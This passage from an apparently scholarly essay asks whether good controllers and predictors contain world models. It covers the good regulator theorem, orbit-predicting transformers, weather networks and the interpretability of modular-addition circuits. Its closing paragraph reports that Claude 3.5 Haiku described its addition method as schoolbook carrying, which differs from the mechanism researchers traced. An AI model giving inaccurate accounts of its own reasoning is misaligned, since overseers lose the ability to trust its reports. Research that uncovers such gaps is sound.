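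Wentworth (2021) argues in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the claim that every good regulator must be a model of its system is false if "model" has its usual sense of reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them. The proof shows only that the best regulators, once needless randomness is removed, behave as if they first worked out the system's state and then acted on it, whether or not they actually do. People who run the simulated sugar factory by setting the workforce at a level halfway between the last output and the target also follow a mapping from states to actions, without knowing what produces the sugar.

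Conant and Ashby saw part of the problem. They noted that adjusting the definitions might seem to let one prove "practically any assertion one likes", and they conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, though these are more complicated than necessary. They also considered devices like Watt's governor inferior because they respond only after something has gone wrong. If the mill connects more machines, the valve has to stay wider open, so the governor's arms have to hang lower and the engine has to run slower. With arms that settle at 30 degrees instead of 34, the spindle turns 58.7 times a minute instead of 60. A cow does better in a cold wind, because nerves in its skin detect the cold before its blood cools. Detecting causes early is therefore useful, but it doesn't make the nerves a model of the cow.

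Wentworth repairs the theorem by adding the condition that the regulator must store information before it knows which of many possible goals it will have to pursue. Similarly, Ana, who memorised the turns to the hospital, can manage without a map like Ben's as long as nobody asks her to go anywhere else.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result about agents with many goals. The term "world model" is ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, and people use it for anything from a learned simulator to a program that generates video. Richens and colleagues mean an approximate table of transition probabilities, which gives, for every state and action, the chance of each possible next state.

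They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can always see which state it is in, that the probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. An agent is a rule that takes a goal and everything that has happened so far and returns an action. A goal can be a long sequence of steps or a choice between such sequences. For every goal with up to *n* steps, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

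A vending machine with two states, running and jammed, shows how one can recover the table. The agent can press the button, which occasionally jams a running machine, or kick it. Kicking a jammed machine frees it with probability 0.7. An observer who doesn't know this number can find it without touching the machine, by giving the agent either-or goals. One of them, starting with the machine running, is to do either of the following:

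- press first, and then free the machine with at most six of the next ten kicks it gets while jammed;
- kick first, and then free it with more than six of those ten kicks.

The first action reveals which option the agent has chosen. The observer then repeats the question with other numbers in place of six:

| Number in the goal | Chance of at most that many | Chance of more | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
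| 5 | 15% | 85% | kick |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | kick |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | press |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | press |

The best agent switches from kicking first to pressing first at seven, so the observer estimates the probability as 7/10, though the switch shows only that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred kicks and a switch at 70, the range narrows to 0.694 to 0.704. An agent with δ = 0.2 must make the same choices in the table, because taking the worse option at six or seven would reduce its chance of success by more than a fifth. An agent with δ = 0.5 could switch anywhere from six to eight. The observer completes the table with three more series of questions, one for each remaining pair of state and action.

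Richens and colleagues prove that for any transition probability *P*, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

A goal of ten kicks has 21 steps, and for the vending machine and a perfect agent, the error is then at most 0.14. With a hundred kicks, it is at most 0.05. As agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions learned to pursue longer goals, the average error shrank in the same way, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

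The formula also allows a successful agent to be wrong about rare events. If a jam happens once in a thousand presses, the permitted error for a hundred tries is about 0.003, three times the probability of a jam. An agent can therefore do very well while treating such a jam as impossible. Ordinary success implies least about what an agent will do when something unusual goes wrong, which is what Boltzmann cared about most.

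An agent that plans only one step ahead is an exception. To have the machine running at the next moment, the agent needs to know only that a kick is more likely than a press to start a jammed machine. Its choice is the same whether the kick works 70 per cent of the time or 7 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, put no useful limits on the probabilities. Their main theorem doesn't cover Watt's governor either, because the governor can't be given a different goal.

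The theorem shows only a limited amount about the inside of an agent. A huge card that listed the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy its conditions. An observer could calculate 0.7 from the card, although the number is not written on it. Richens and colleagues accept that their proof shows only that the agent's choices determine a model. They make no claim about whether the agent uses the model to plan, or about what the agent knows. Their result is still much stronger than the good regulator theorem, which they criticise because it would count a regulator as a model even if it did the same thing in every state.

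The table also omits some of what a mechanist would want. If the pressure in a boiler and the needle on its gauge change within the same time step, the table is the same whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure. The difference matters for predicting what happens to the pressure when somebody bends the needle. Richens and colleagues compare their result with an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which implies that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment. The earlier theorem brings the two accounts of understanding much closer together, because someone who meets a strict version of Boltzmann's disturbance condition would need the causal knowledge that Salmon wanted, at least in the environments that the theorem covers.

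Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the main theorem to agents that sometimes act at random. These agents must succeed more than half as often as the best agent, because an agent that tossed a coin between two options would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. For example, the agent can choose between freeing the machine several times in a row and failing to free it once. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7, the best agent prefers three successes to one failure, because 0.7³ is 0.34 and the chance of a failure is 0.3. But it prefers one failure to four successes, because 0.7⁴ is 0.24. These two choices alone show that the probability is between 0.68 and 0.72.

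More surprisingly, Cifuentes proves that the result holds even when the agent cannot see which state it is in. After its first choice, the agent can act at random and still do as well as possible, because there is no penalty for taking a long time. It may achieve the goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals concern only what the agent can observe, and might fail if time mattered. An agent that makes the right first choice but cannot tell a jammed machine from a running one is a strange example of understanding, so this extension probably reflects the choice of goals more than what competence requires.

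### Good orbits and bad forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts well has found the law behind its data. They chose planetary motion because astronomers could predict it before they knew the law behind it. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two bodies, proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them.

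Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the next position in each sequence. The network had 109 million weights. On solar systems it had not seen before, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

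They then trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces and had the network predict the rest, which it did badly. They repeated the test with thousands of simulated solar systems, and used a program that searches for short formulas to find the law that the network's answers followed. In five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the masses, and three of the five didn't include the distance. When they gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

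A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, much as gold and wood fall equally fast, so the network may have had no way to learn the masses. But that doesn't explain why it failed the test on our solar system, where Vafa and colleagues had rescaled the forces so that the masses didn't matter. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which visibly affect each other's paths, and again got a nonsensical law.

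This does not contradict the theorem about agents, because the network pursued no goals. It also came close to having a world model in Richens's sense, since it predicted very accurately what would happen next. Vafa and colleagues use the term for something more demanding, a description of the system's state that the network relies on when learning a new task. They found the same gap in the board game Othello. Networks that nearly always predicted legal moves often made mistakes when asked to reconstruct the board, but the mistakes left the same moves legal, so the networks had learned about as much of the board as their task required.

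In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure partly to how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an arbitrary label, so the network had to learn from the data which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the true coordinates from the network's internal representations of the labels, they got an *R*² of about 0.86. Without an accurate representation of a planet's distance from the sun, the network was unlikely to find a law that depends on that distance.

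They therefore gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With a hundred positions, Liu and colleagues could read the dimensions of the ellipse off the network's internal activity almost perfectly, with an *R*² of about 0.998, but the force only at about 0.9. With two positions, they could read off the force better than the dimensions, with an *R*² of about 0.999 for the force.

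Newton's method needs only two positions to predict the next one. For example, in the simulation's units, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in 0.2 units of time. Without any force, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull shifts it 0.040 towards the centre, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. But the method is sensitive to noise. If both positions are off by 0.01 in opposite directions, the planet's calculated speed is wrong by 10 per cent. Fitting an ellipse to a hundred positions averages such errors out.

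The networks that fitted ellipses therefore predicted better than the ones that computed forces, so a user who chose the most accurate network would have chosen one with less of the mechanism in it. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model, and speculate that only a network that has learned the force could predict accurately in situations unlike its training data. For example, planets near two stars don't follow simple ellipses. But all the suns in their simulation had the same mass, so even the Newtonian network could not have learned that a heavier sun pulls harder. The part of Newton's law that it did learn was correct, as was the other networks' description of the orbits.

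### A model for whom?

So a controller that works well may contain a single reading, a table of probabilities or part of a law, depending on how varied its tasks are and how much its environment can change. The more it has to handle, the more a pragmatist and a representationalist will agree about it. They can still disagree about the vending machine, because a complete table records that a kick works 70 per cent of the time but not what the kick does to the coin stuck inside.

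Owning a controller isn't enough to understand the system it controls, whatever the controller contains. A mill worker could work beside Watt's governor for years and know only that the engine ran steadily. If somebody explained to her that the angle of the governor's arms, which controls the valve, varies with the engine's speed, she could tell how fast the engine was running by looking at the arms.

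Reading a neural network is harder. The method of Richens and colleagues requires an agent that accepts the right goals, and it gives the observer probabilities but not the reasons for them. Liu and colleagues found the force in their network by searching for it, which they could do because they already knew Newton's law.

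## Can a model that predicts well but cannot be inspected explain what it predicts?

Liu and colleagues looked inside their network to find out what it had learned about orbits. Most scientists who use neural networks never do this, because they want to learn about things like diseases or storms rather than networks. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that they can often learn about such things from a network whose workings nobody can follow. She distinguishes understanding how a model works, which opacity limits, from using the model to understand the world. She holds that the main limit on the latter is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to its target system.

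She starts with a transparent model. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling simulated a neighbourhood on a checkerboard, using two kinds of coins for two groups of people and empty squares for vacant houses. If fewer than 30 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind, it moves to the nearest empty square, and this continues until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin with eight neighbours stays where it is when five of them are of the other kind.

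Anyone can follow every step of Schelling's model of segregation, but when it was published in 1971 it did not explain why any actual city was segregated. It showed that mild preferences could produce segregation without racist institutions, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. A how-actually explanation also needs evidence that such preferences govern where people move, and researchers did not find any until around 1990, and then not much. The model had not changed in the meantime, and it would have explained none of the segregation if they had found that institutions caused all of it.

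Sullivan adds that people routinely ignore how a model does its calculations. A climate model may need to compute factorials, such as 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which a program can do in at least two ways. Not knowing which method the program uses doesn't reduce a climatologist's understanding of the climate.

### Three equally opaque networks

She then compares three neural networks that are about equally hard to follow. One sorts photographs of skin lesions into harmless moles and melanomas, and its developers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already had extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous, so link uncertainty is low. Sullivan thinks a doctor can use this network to explain to a patient why a mole needs a biopsy, at least if the patient is white, since most of the training photographs showed white skin.

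Sullivan's second example, Deep Patient, is a network that learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict 78 conditions. It was good at predicting schizophrenia, which doctors find difficult, but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected that it had trouble with diabetes because doctors test for it at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about a patient. If so, the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, which don't cause disease. Sullivan concludes that researchers can use the network to form hypotheses about diseases, but that it doesn't yet explain why people get them.

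The third network predicted from five photographs of a person's face whether the person was gay or straight. Its accuracy was 91 per cent for men and 83 per cent for women, on a measure where random guessing scores 50. The researchers took this to support a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the photographs came from dating sites, and the network responded partly to grooming and to how people pose, which have nothing to do with the shape of the face. Link uncertainty is therefore vast, and the network gives no understanding of what causes sexual orientation.

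### The reply of Räz and Beisbart

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept that link uncertainty matters, but point out that this does not make opacity harmless. The three networks are equally opaque, so comparing them cannot show what difference opacity makes.

They also reject the comparison with factorials. A climatologist who uses a program to calculate a factorial still knows what it computes and can state the rule in one line, but nobody can state the rule by which a network recognises handwritten digits. A standard training set has 60,000 images, each 28 pixels square. Even if every pixel were either black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶, and the only complete description of how the network classifies them is the network itself. Schelling's rule, by contrast, can be stated in one sentence, and people can reason about it.

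Skeptics mainly argue that a network can predict well for the wrong reasons. They cite a program for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital, which Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. It had learned from patient records that asthma lowers the risk of dying. Patients with asthma did die less often in those records, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the program to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. The researchers noticed the mistake because the program's rules were readable, and they decided not to use a more accurate neural network that might have learned the same thing.

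Räz and Beisbart conclude that link uncertainty and opacity are not independent. Knowing whether a model is connected to its target in the right way requires knowing which features it relies on, and that is knowledge about the model. Sullivan's own cases support them, since the evidence against the face classifier includes facts about what it responded to. She allows for some inspection, for example with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. But such a map covers one image at a time, and some popular kinds look much the same after someone scrambles the network's weights.

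They grant that an opaque network can add to people's understanding of a subject by revealing correlations or suggesting what to investigate, but they deny that it can explain why something happens. This seems right about the pneumonia case, but the researchers could have remedied it without inspecting the network's internals, by entering the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and comparing the predictions. How much one can learn about a network by changing its inputs is partly an empirical question.

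Sullivan has since developed the comparison with Schelling in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, which treats learned models as highly idealised toy models that can succeed without resembling their targets. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, instead treats them as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity but not what produces it, as Balmer's formula does for the lines of hydrogen. More measurements of hydrogen would make physicists surer that the formula holds, but would never make it an explanation. If networks are like this, removing link uncertainty is not enough to make them explanatory.

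### Forecasts without equations

Weather forecasting is a good test of these claims because meteorologists have models built from known physics. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each box changes. Developers of a learned model instead train a neural network on decades of past weather, usually from a reconstruction called ERA5, to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its current state. To forecast further ahead, they feed the output back in. The network contains none of the conventional model's equations, but physics enters indirectly because ERA5 itself comes from a physics-based model corrected with observations.

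In 2026 a learned model gives the best forecasts of where hurricanes will go. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, describe Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, which they trained on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. For storms in 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts missed the storm's centre by 230 kilometres on average, compared with 370 kilometres for the leading physics-based system, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Its three-day forecasts of wind speed were also 3.75 knots more accurate than those of an American model designed for hurricanes. Google DeepMind (2026) says three-day forecasts are now as good as two-day forecasts used to be.

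The US National Hurricane Center began using DeepMind's model in 2025. By September 2026, it was predicting storm tracks more accurately than every other publicly available model and the centre's own official forecasts, according to Lowry (2026) in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. In early October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that DeepMind's model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the hurricane came ashore there.

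Learned models have been worse at predicting how strong storms will be. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on 178 cyclones. The best, also from DeepMind, located storms more accurately than the European system in about 90 per cent of the cases they could compare in 2025, but the peak winds it forecast were too weak. They add that such scores establish skill "without identifying the physical mechanisms learned".

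### Removing the water from a hurricane

In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) looked for the physics in Pangu-Weather, an early learned weather model, by disturbing its starting state. They started from the average weather of a season, which is smoother than the weather on any actual day. Because the network would normally change this average, they measured the change over one step and subtracted it at every step, which left only the effects of the disturbances they added. They expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe immediately, because nothing in the training ruled this out.

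In one experiment they lowered the pressure in a patch of air about five and a half kilometres above the North Pacific, without adding the winds that normally circle a low. After an hour, air was flowing towards the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours it had reached 10 metres per second and was veering to the right, and after six hours it was blowing around the low instead of into it. This is what should happen, because the earth's rotation deflects moving air to the right in the northern hemisphere. When they repeated the experiment at the equator, where the deflection is weakest, the wind turned more slowly.

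Hakim and Masanam also placed areas of low pressure over the tropical Atlantic in late summer. Lows shallower than about 5 hectopascals (hPa), or half a per cent of normal air pressure, did not grow. Deeper ones became hurricanes, and the deeper they were at the start, the further north they curved. When they reran a low that had grown quickly, this time with all the water vapour removed from the air, it died out. Real hurricanes get their energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, but the network has no variable for that heat.

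De Regt's qualitative criterion concerns consequences like these. A meteorologist who understands hurricanes can tell without calculating that none will form in dry air. Hakim and Masanam meet the criterion, since they knew roughly what to expect from physics in every experiment and could therefore judge the network's answers. The network doesn't meet it in the same way, because it reaches the result about dry air only by calculating the weather of the whole globe. But its forecasts are qualitatively right in situations unlike any in its training data, which is good evidence that it has learned more than a list of past weather maps. Hakim and Masanam claim agreement only "qualitatively, if not quantitatively", however, and they did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model.

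Pangu-Weather does worse with much smaller disturbances. In the real atmosphere, a tiny change grows very quickly at first, and this "butterfly effect" limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that the network does not reproduce this rapid growth, so someone who trusted it would conclude that weather is predictable without limit.

### A storm stronger than any in the training data

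Boltzmann's disturbance condition concerns unforeseen conditions, and in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created such conditions on purpose. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but missing from the records. They trained FourCastNet, a learned model, on the weather of 1979 to 2015, but left out every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another on data from which they had removed the same number of moments, chosen at random from those without strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random weights.

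All versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well. Sun and colleagues then tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, which in ERA5 means a pressure below 970 hPa. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 kilometres an hour within a day in 2023. They ran 255 forecasts of Lee with each version, and the results were as follows:

| Training data | Forecasts of Hurricane Lee |
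|---|---|
| All storms | nearly all fall below 970 hPa, about a day late |
| A random quarter removed, strong storms kept | much the same |
| Storms below 988 hPa removed | all weaken at first, then stay above 980 hPa for five days |

The network trained without strong storms forecast a moderate hurricane instead of a devastating one, and its output gave no sign of the error. Marta's nephew, by contrast, knew that his card didn't cover the empty gauge glass. When Sun and colleagues started the network from a storm stronger than any in its tropical training data, the forecast storm weakened towards intensities found in that data.

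The network's training data included pressures below 988 hPa outside the tropics, where winter storms often reach them. These examples didn't help, apparently because winter storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air and have a different pattern of winds. Tropical storms from other regions did help. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms only from the western Pacific, the network still forecast some of that region's Category 5 storms well below 970 hPa, having learned from those in other oceans. Their paper *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* discusses the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024 in similar terms. A storm that is unprecedented in one place may resemble one in the training data from somewhere else.

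So the network generalised across places but not to greater strength. A physics-based model doesn't depend on examples in this way, because its equations are the same for a pressure of 920 hPa as for 1,000. Sun and colleagues also checked one of those equations. In a hurricane, the pull towards low pressure has to match what is needed to keep the air moving in a circle,

*g* × slope = *V*²/*r* + *fV*,

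where *V* is the wind speed, *r* the distance from the centre, *g* the strength of gravity and *f* the effect of the earth's rotation. The slope is that of a surface of equal pressure, which dips towards the centre. With a wind of 50 metres per second, 50 kilometres from the centre at a latitude of 20 degrees, it has to dip by about 5 metres per kilometre. The storms in ERA5 obey this rule. The forecast storms broke it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and the version trained on all storms did no better than the one without strong storms. That version forecast Category 5 hurricanes fairly well with winds and pressures that don't fit together.

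Sun and colleagues tested only one model, an old one by 2026 standards, because training it 25 times already took a lot of computing. Alet and colleagues say their results challenge the view that machine learning does badly on extreme events. Both can be right, because DeepMind's model learned from the strongest storms on record, while Sun and colleagues asked about storms stronger than those. Models can also do badly on storms that are rare in their behaviour rather than their strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the few storms that turned abruptly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

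### Who understands the storm?

DeepMind's model predicts winds, temperatures and pressures for the whole globe, every six hours, as well as the landfall of Isaias. With only the landfall, a forecaster would be like someone consulting de Regt's oracle. But a hurricane's track depends mainly on large-scale winds, so she can look at the predicted winds around Isaias and see what carries it towards Florida. This is an ordinary meteorological explanation, and within days she can check it against the real winds. She doesn't need to know how the network calculated its predictions. So for tracks, Sullivan seems to be right that opacity does little harm.

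Being unable to inspect the model does more harm when forecasting a storm's strength. The model's grid squares are about 28 kilometres wide, too coarse to show a hurricane's strongest winds, so Alet and colleagues trained the network to output the peak wind separately. If the forecast is 120 knots, the forecaster can point to warm water and favourable winds higher up, but she can't find anything in the predicted atmosphere that explains why the peak is 120 knots rather than 90. If she passes the number on anyway, she is doing what the owner of Marta's building does when he calls Marta.

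Whether the network understands the storm depends on the account. De Regt's account applies to scientists who use a theory, and the network has no theory. Wilkenfeld's requires a representation that one could modify to get correct inferences. The experiment with dry air comes close to meeting this requirement, although Hakim and Masanam, rather than the network, made the modifications. Boltzmann's is the hardest to satisfy. FourCastNet trained without the strong storms clearly fails the disturbance condition, and nobody knows how DeepMind's model would perform on a hurricane stronger than any on record. It seems fair to say that the forecaster understands the storm's track with the network's help, and that neither fully understands its strength.

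She can also use a learned model to explore what might happen. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, searched for small changes to its starting state that would have turned it west into the United States, as Hurricane Sandy turned in 2012. They found some, and the resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. This is a how-possibly explanation in Sullivan's sense. Sun's experiment gives her reason, though, to run the same starting state through a physics-based model before using the result to plan a sea wall. Sullivan similarly argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that the more harm a mistake could do, the better the evidence for a model has to be and the more transparent the model has to be.

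### Is prediction enough?

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) count weather networks among the models that predict without explaining, because they do not reveal the reusable mechanisms that science looks for. They cite the orbit experiment of Vafa and colleagues, and networks trained on data from single cells, in which researchers found which genes are active together but not which genes control which. They conclude that developers must build models around mechanisms from the start. The evidence from weather is more mixed, because Pangu-Weather needs water vapour to produce a hurricane, although nobody designed that requirement into it.

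King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, objects that people usually choose a predictive model's question, data and measure of success. The model need not form hypotheses or design experiments to decide between them, whereas King's robot Adam did both in studying yeast genes. This is a good reason not to call a weather-forecasting network a scientist, but it has less bearing on whether scientists can understand something by using the network, since telescopes also help scientists understand things without forming hypotheses.

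Alet and colleagues may already have learned something about hurricanes in this way. Their network predicts a storm's strength well from coarse data, although meteorologists thought that strength depended heavily on small-scale processes in and around the core, which a coarse grid cannot show. The large-scale weather must therefore contain more information about strength than they had recognised. Räz and Beisbart complained that Deep Patient showed only that one can predict diseases from records, which is a fact about prediction and not about disease. That complaint is weaker here, because how closely a hurricane's strength is tied to the weather around it is a fact about hurricanes. But researchers can't tell from the forecasts which features of that weather matter. To find out, they would have to remove the features one at a time, as Hakim and Masanam removed the water vapour, or find the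 part of the network that uses them.

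## Can a neural network be understood by taking its mechanism apart?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the parts of a trained network that produce its behaviour, much as Salmon took apart his watch. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe that these researchers seek the kind of explanation the new mechanists describe, in which parts and activities are organised so that they produce a phenomenon. This approach puts the representational account into practice. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require an explanation to refer to real things inside the network and to follow an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. The explanation's intermediate steps must match the network's, as well as its outputs.

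These researchers have advantages that no biologist has. They can read every weight exactly, repeat any experiment with the same result, and change any part of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of a body. So if they fail to understand a network, the reason isn't a lack of data.

### Features and circuits

Researchers who look for parts in a network have to assume that it has parts. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) call the basic part a feature, which is an interpretable property that the network encodes, such as a curve in a photograph. A circuit is a group of features, linked by weights, that carries out a task, and might, for example, combine several curves into a wheel.

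Ideally each unit would encode one feature, but many units respond to several unrelated things. Suppose one unit is active for wheels and windows, and another for wheels and faces. Neither unit alone can identify a wheel, but the two are active together only when there is a wheel, or both a window and a face. Researchers therefore usually look for features in patterns of activity across many units, which they call directions.

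Many researchers also assume that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. If this universality hypothesis were false, they would have to analyze each new network from scratch.

### Adding on a clock

One of the field's best-known successes involves a small network that does clock arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 plus 50 is 37. The network has about 227,000 weights and receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. Its training set was 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It first memorised these and failed on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the training set it also got nearly all the others right.

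They found that the network had learned to turn numbers into angles. A 12-hour clock shows the method. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240. They add up to 450 degrees, which is 90 degrees past a full turn, or 3 o'clock.

The network stores each angle as two numbers, its cosine and sine, so it can't simply add the angles. It combines the numbers by the rules that students learn in trigonometry:

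cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

For 7 and 8, the first rule gives 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which are the cosine and sine of 90 degrees. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the result, and outputs the answer with the highest score. On the 12-hour clock, 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

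With 113 numbers on the dial, neighbours are only 3.2 degrees apart, so a wrong answer can score 0.998 when the correct answer scores 1. The network avoids this problem by using five dials at once. On one dial, each step from a number to the next goes 14/113 of the way round, or about 45 degrees. On the others, each step goes 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of the way round. Each dial places a different wrong answer next to the correct one. If the five scores count equally, the correct answer gets 5, an answer that is off by one gets about −2, and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, gets only 2.6.

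Nanda and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. It did much worse when they removed any one of the five dials from its output, and slightly better when they removed everything except the five dials. They also replaced the activity of 433 of its 512 hidden units with short trigonometric formulas, one per unit, and its accuracy didn't change.

Because they knew the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could also measure progress that the network's test results did not show. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network's results on new sums hardly improved, but the dials were already forming. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed what was left of the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when it would come.

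### The clock or the pizza

Networks can apparently learn different methods for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar networks to add numbers modulo 59. They concluded that one had learned the clock method and that the other located the point halfway between the two numbers on the dial.

On the 12-hour clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and the point halfway between them lies at 225 degrees. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their halfway point lies opposite, at 45 degrees. All pairs that add up to 3 have their halfway points on this same line through the centre. A network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the point is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. The method fails when the two numbers face each other, because their halfway point is then at the centre, whatever their sum. This happens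 with 1 and 7, which add up to 8, and with 2 and 8, which add up to 10. Several dials together make up for this. One of the pizza network's dials gave the right answer only 33 per cent of the time, but three together gave it 91 per cent of the time.

Zhong and colleagues could tell the methods apart because a pizza network should give its answer a lower score when the two numbers are far apart on the dial. A formula that includes this effect explained 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from one dial of the second network, while the clock formula explained 75 per cent.

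In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) deny that the two networks work differently. The supposed difference had looked like a perfect example for representationalists, because anyone who knew only that both networks add correctly would miss it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Zhong's own networks and studied all the units that belong to one dial together, instead of one by one. In both networks, the combined activity of these units formed the same flat disc, which is the pizza. The team then trained hundreds more networks and concluded that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

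In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken and colleagues also describe a more abstract method that fits both kinds of network. It resembles finding a number from its remainders. Suppose we want to add 7 and 8 on a 12-hour clock. Divided by 3, they leave remainders 1 and 2, which add up to 3, so the answer must leave remainder 0 when divided by 3. Divided by 4, they leave remainders 3 and 0, so the answer must leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The only hour that fits both results is 3. In the network, each dial similarly narrows down the candidates, though only approximately, because 113, unlike 12, is prime.

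Nanda's tests still hold, since the dispute is only about what the network does between turning numbers into positions on a few dials and scoring the answers with cosines. But Nanda and colleagues had said that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm, and their account may have had one step wrong even though it passed unusually strict tests. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the universality hypothesis also has more support than it seemed to have in 2023. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) adds another case in its favour, an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures by the same trigonometric rules.

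### From toy networks to language models

The adding network has only one task, and taking it apart still required a lot of manual work. Language models have far more weights and tasks, so researchers usually trace one small piece of behaviour at a time.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, traces how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. The researchers found two parallel paths. One estimates the answer at around 92. The other uses only the last digits to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one.

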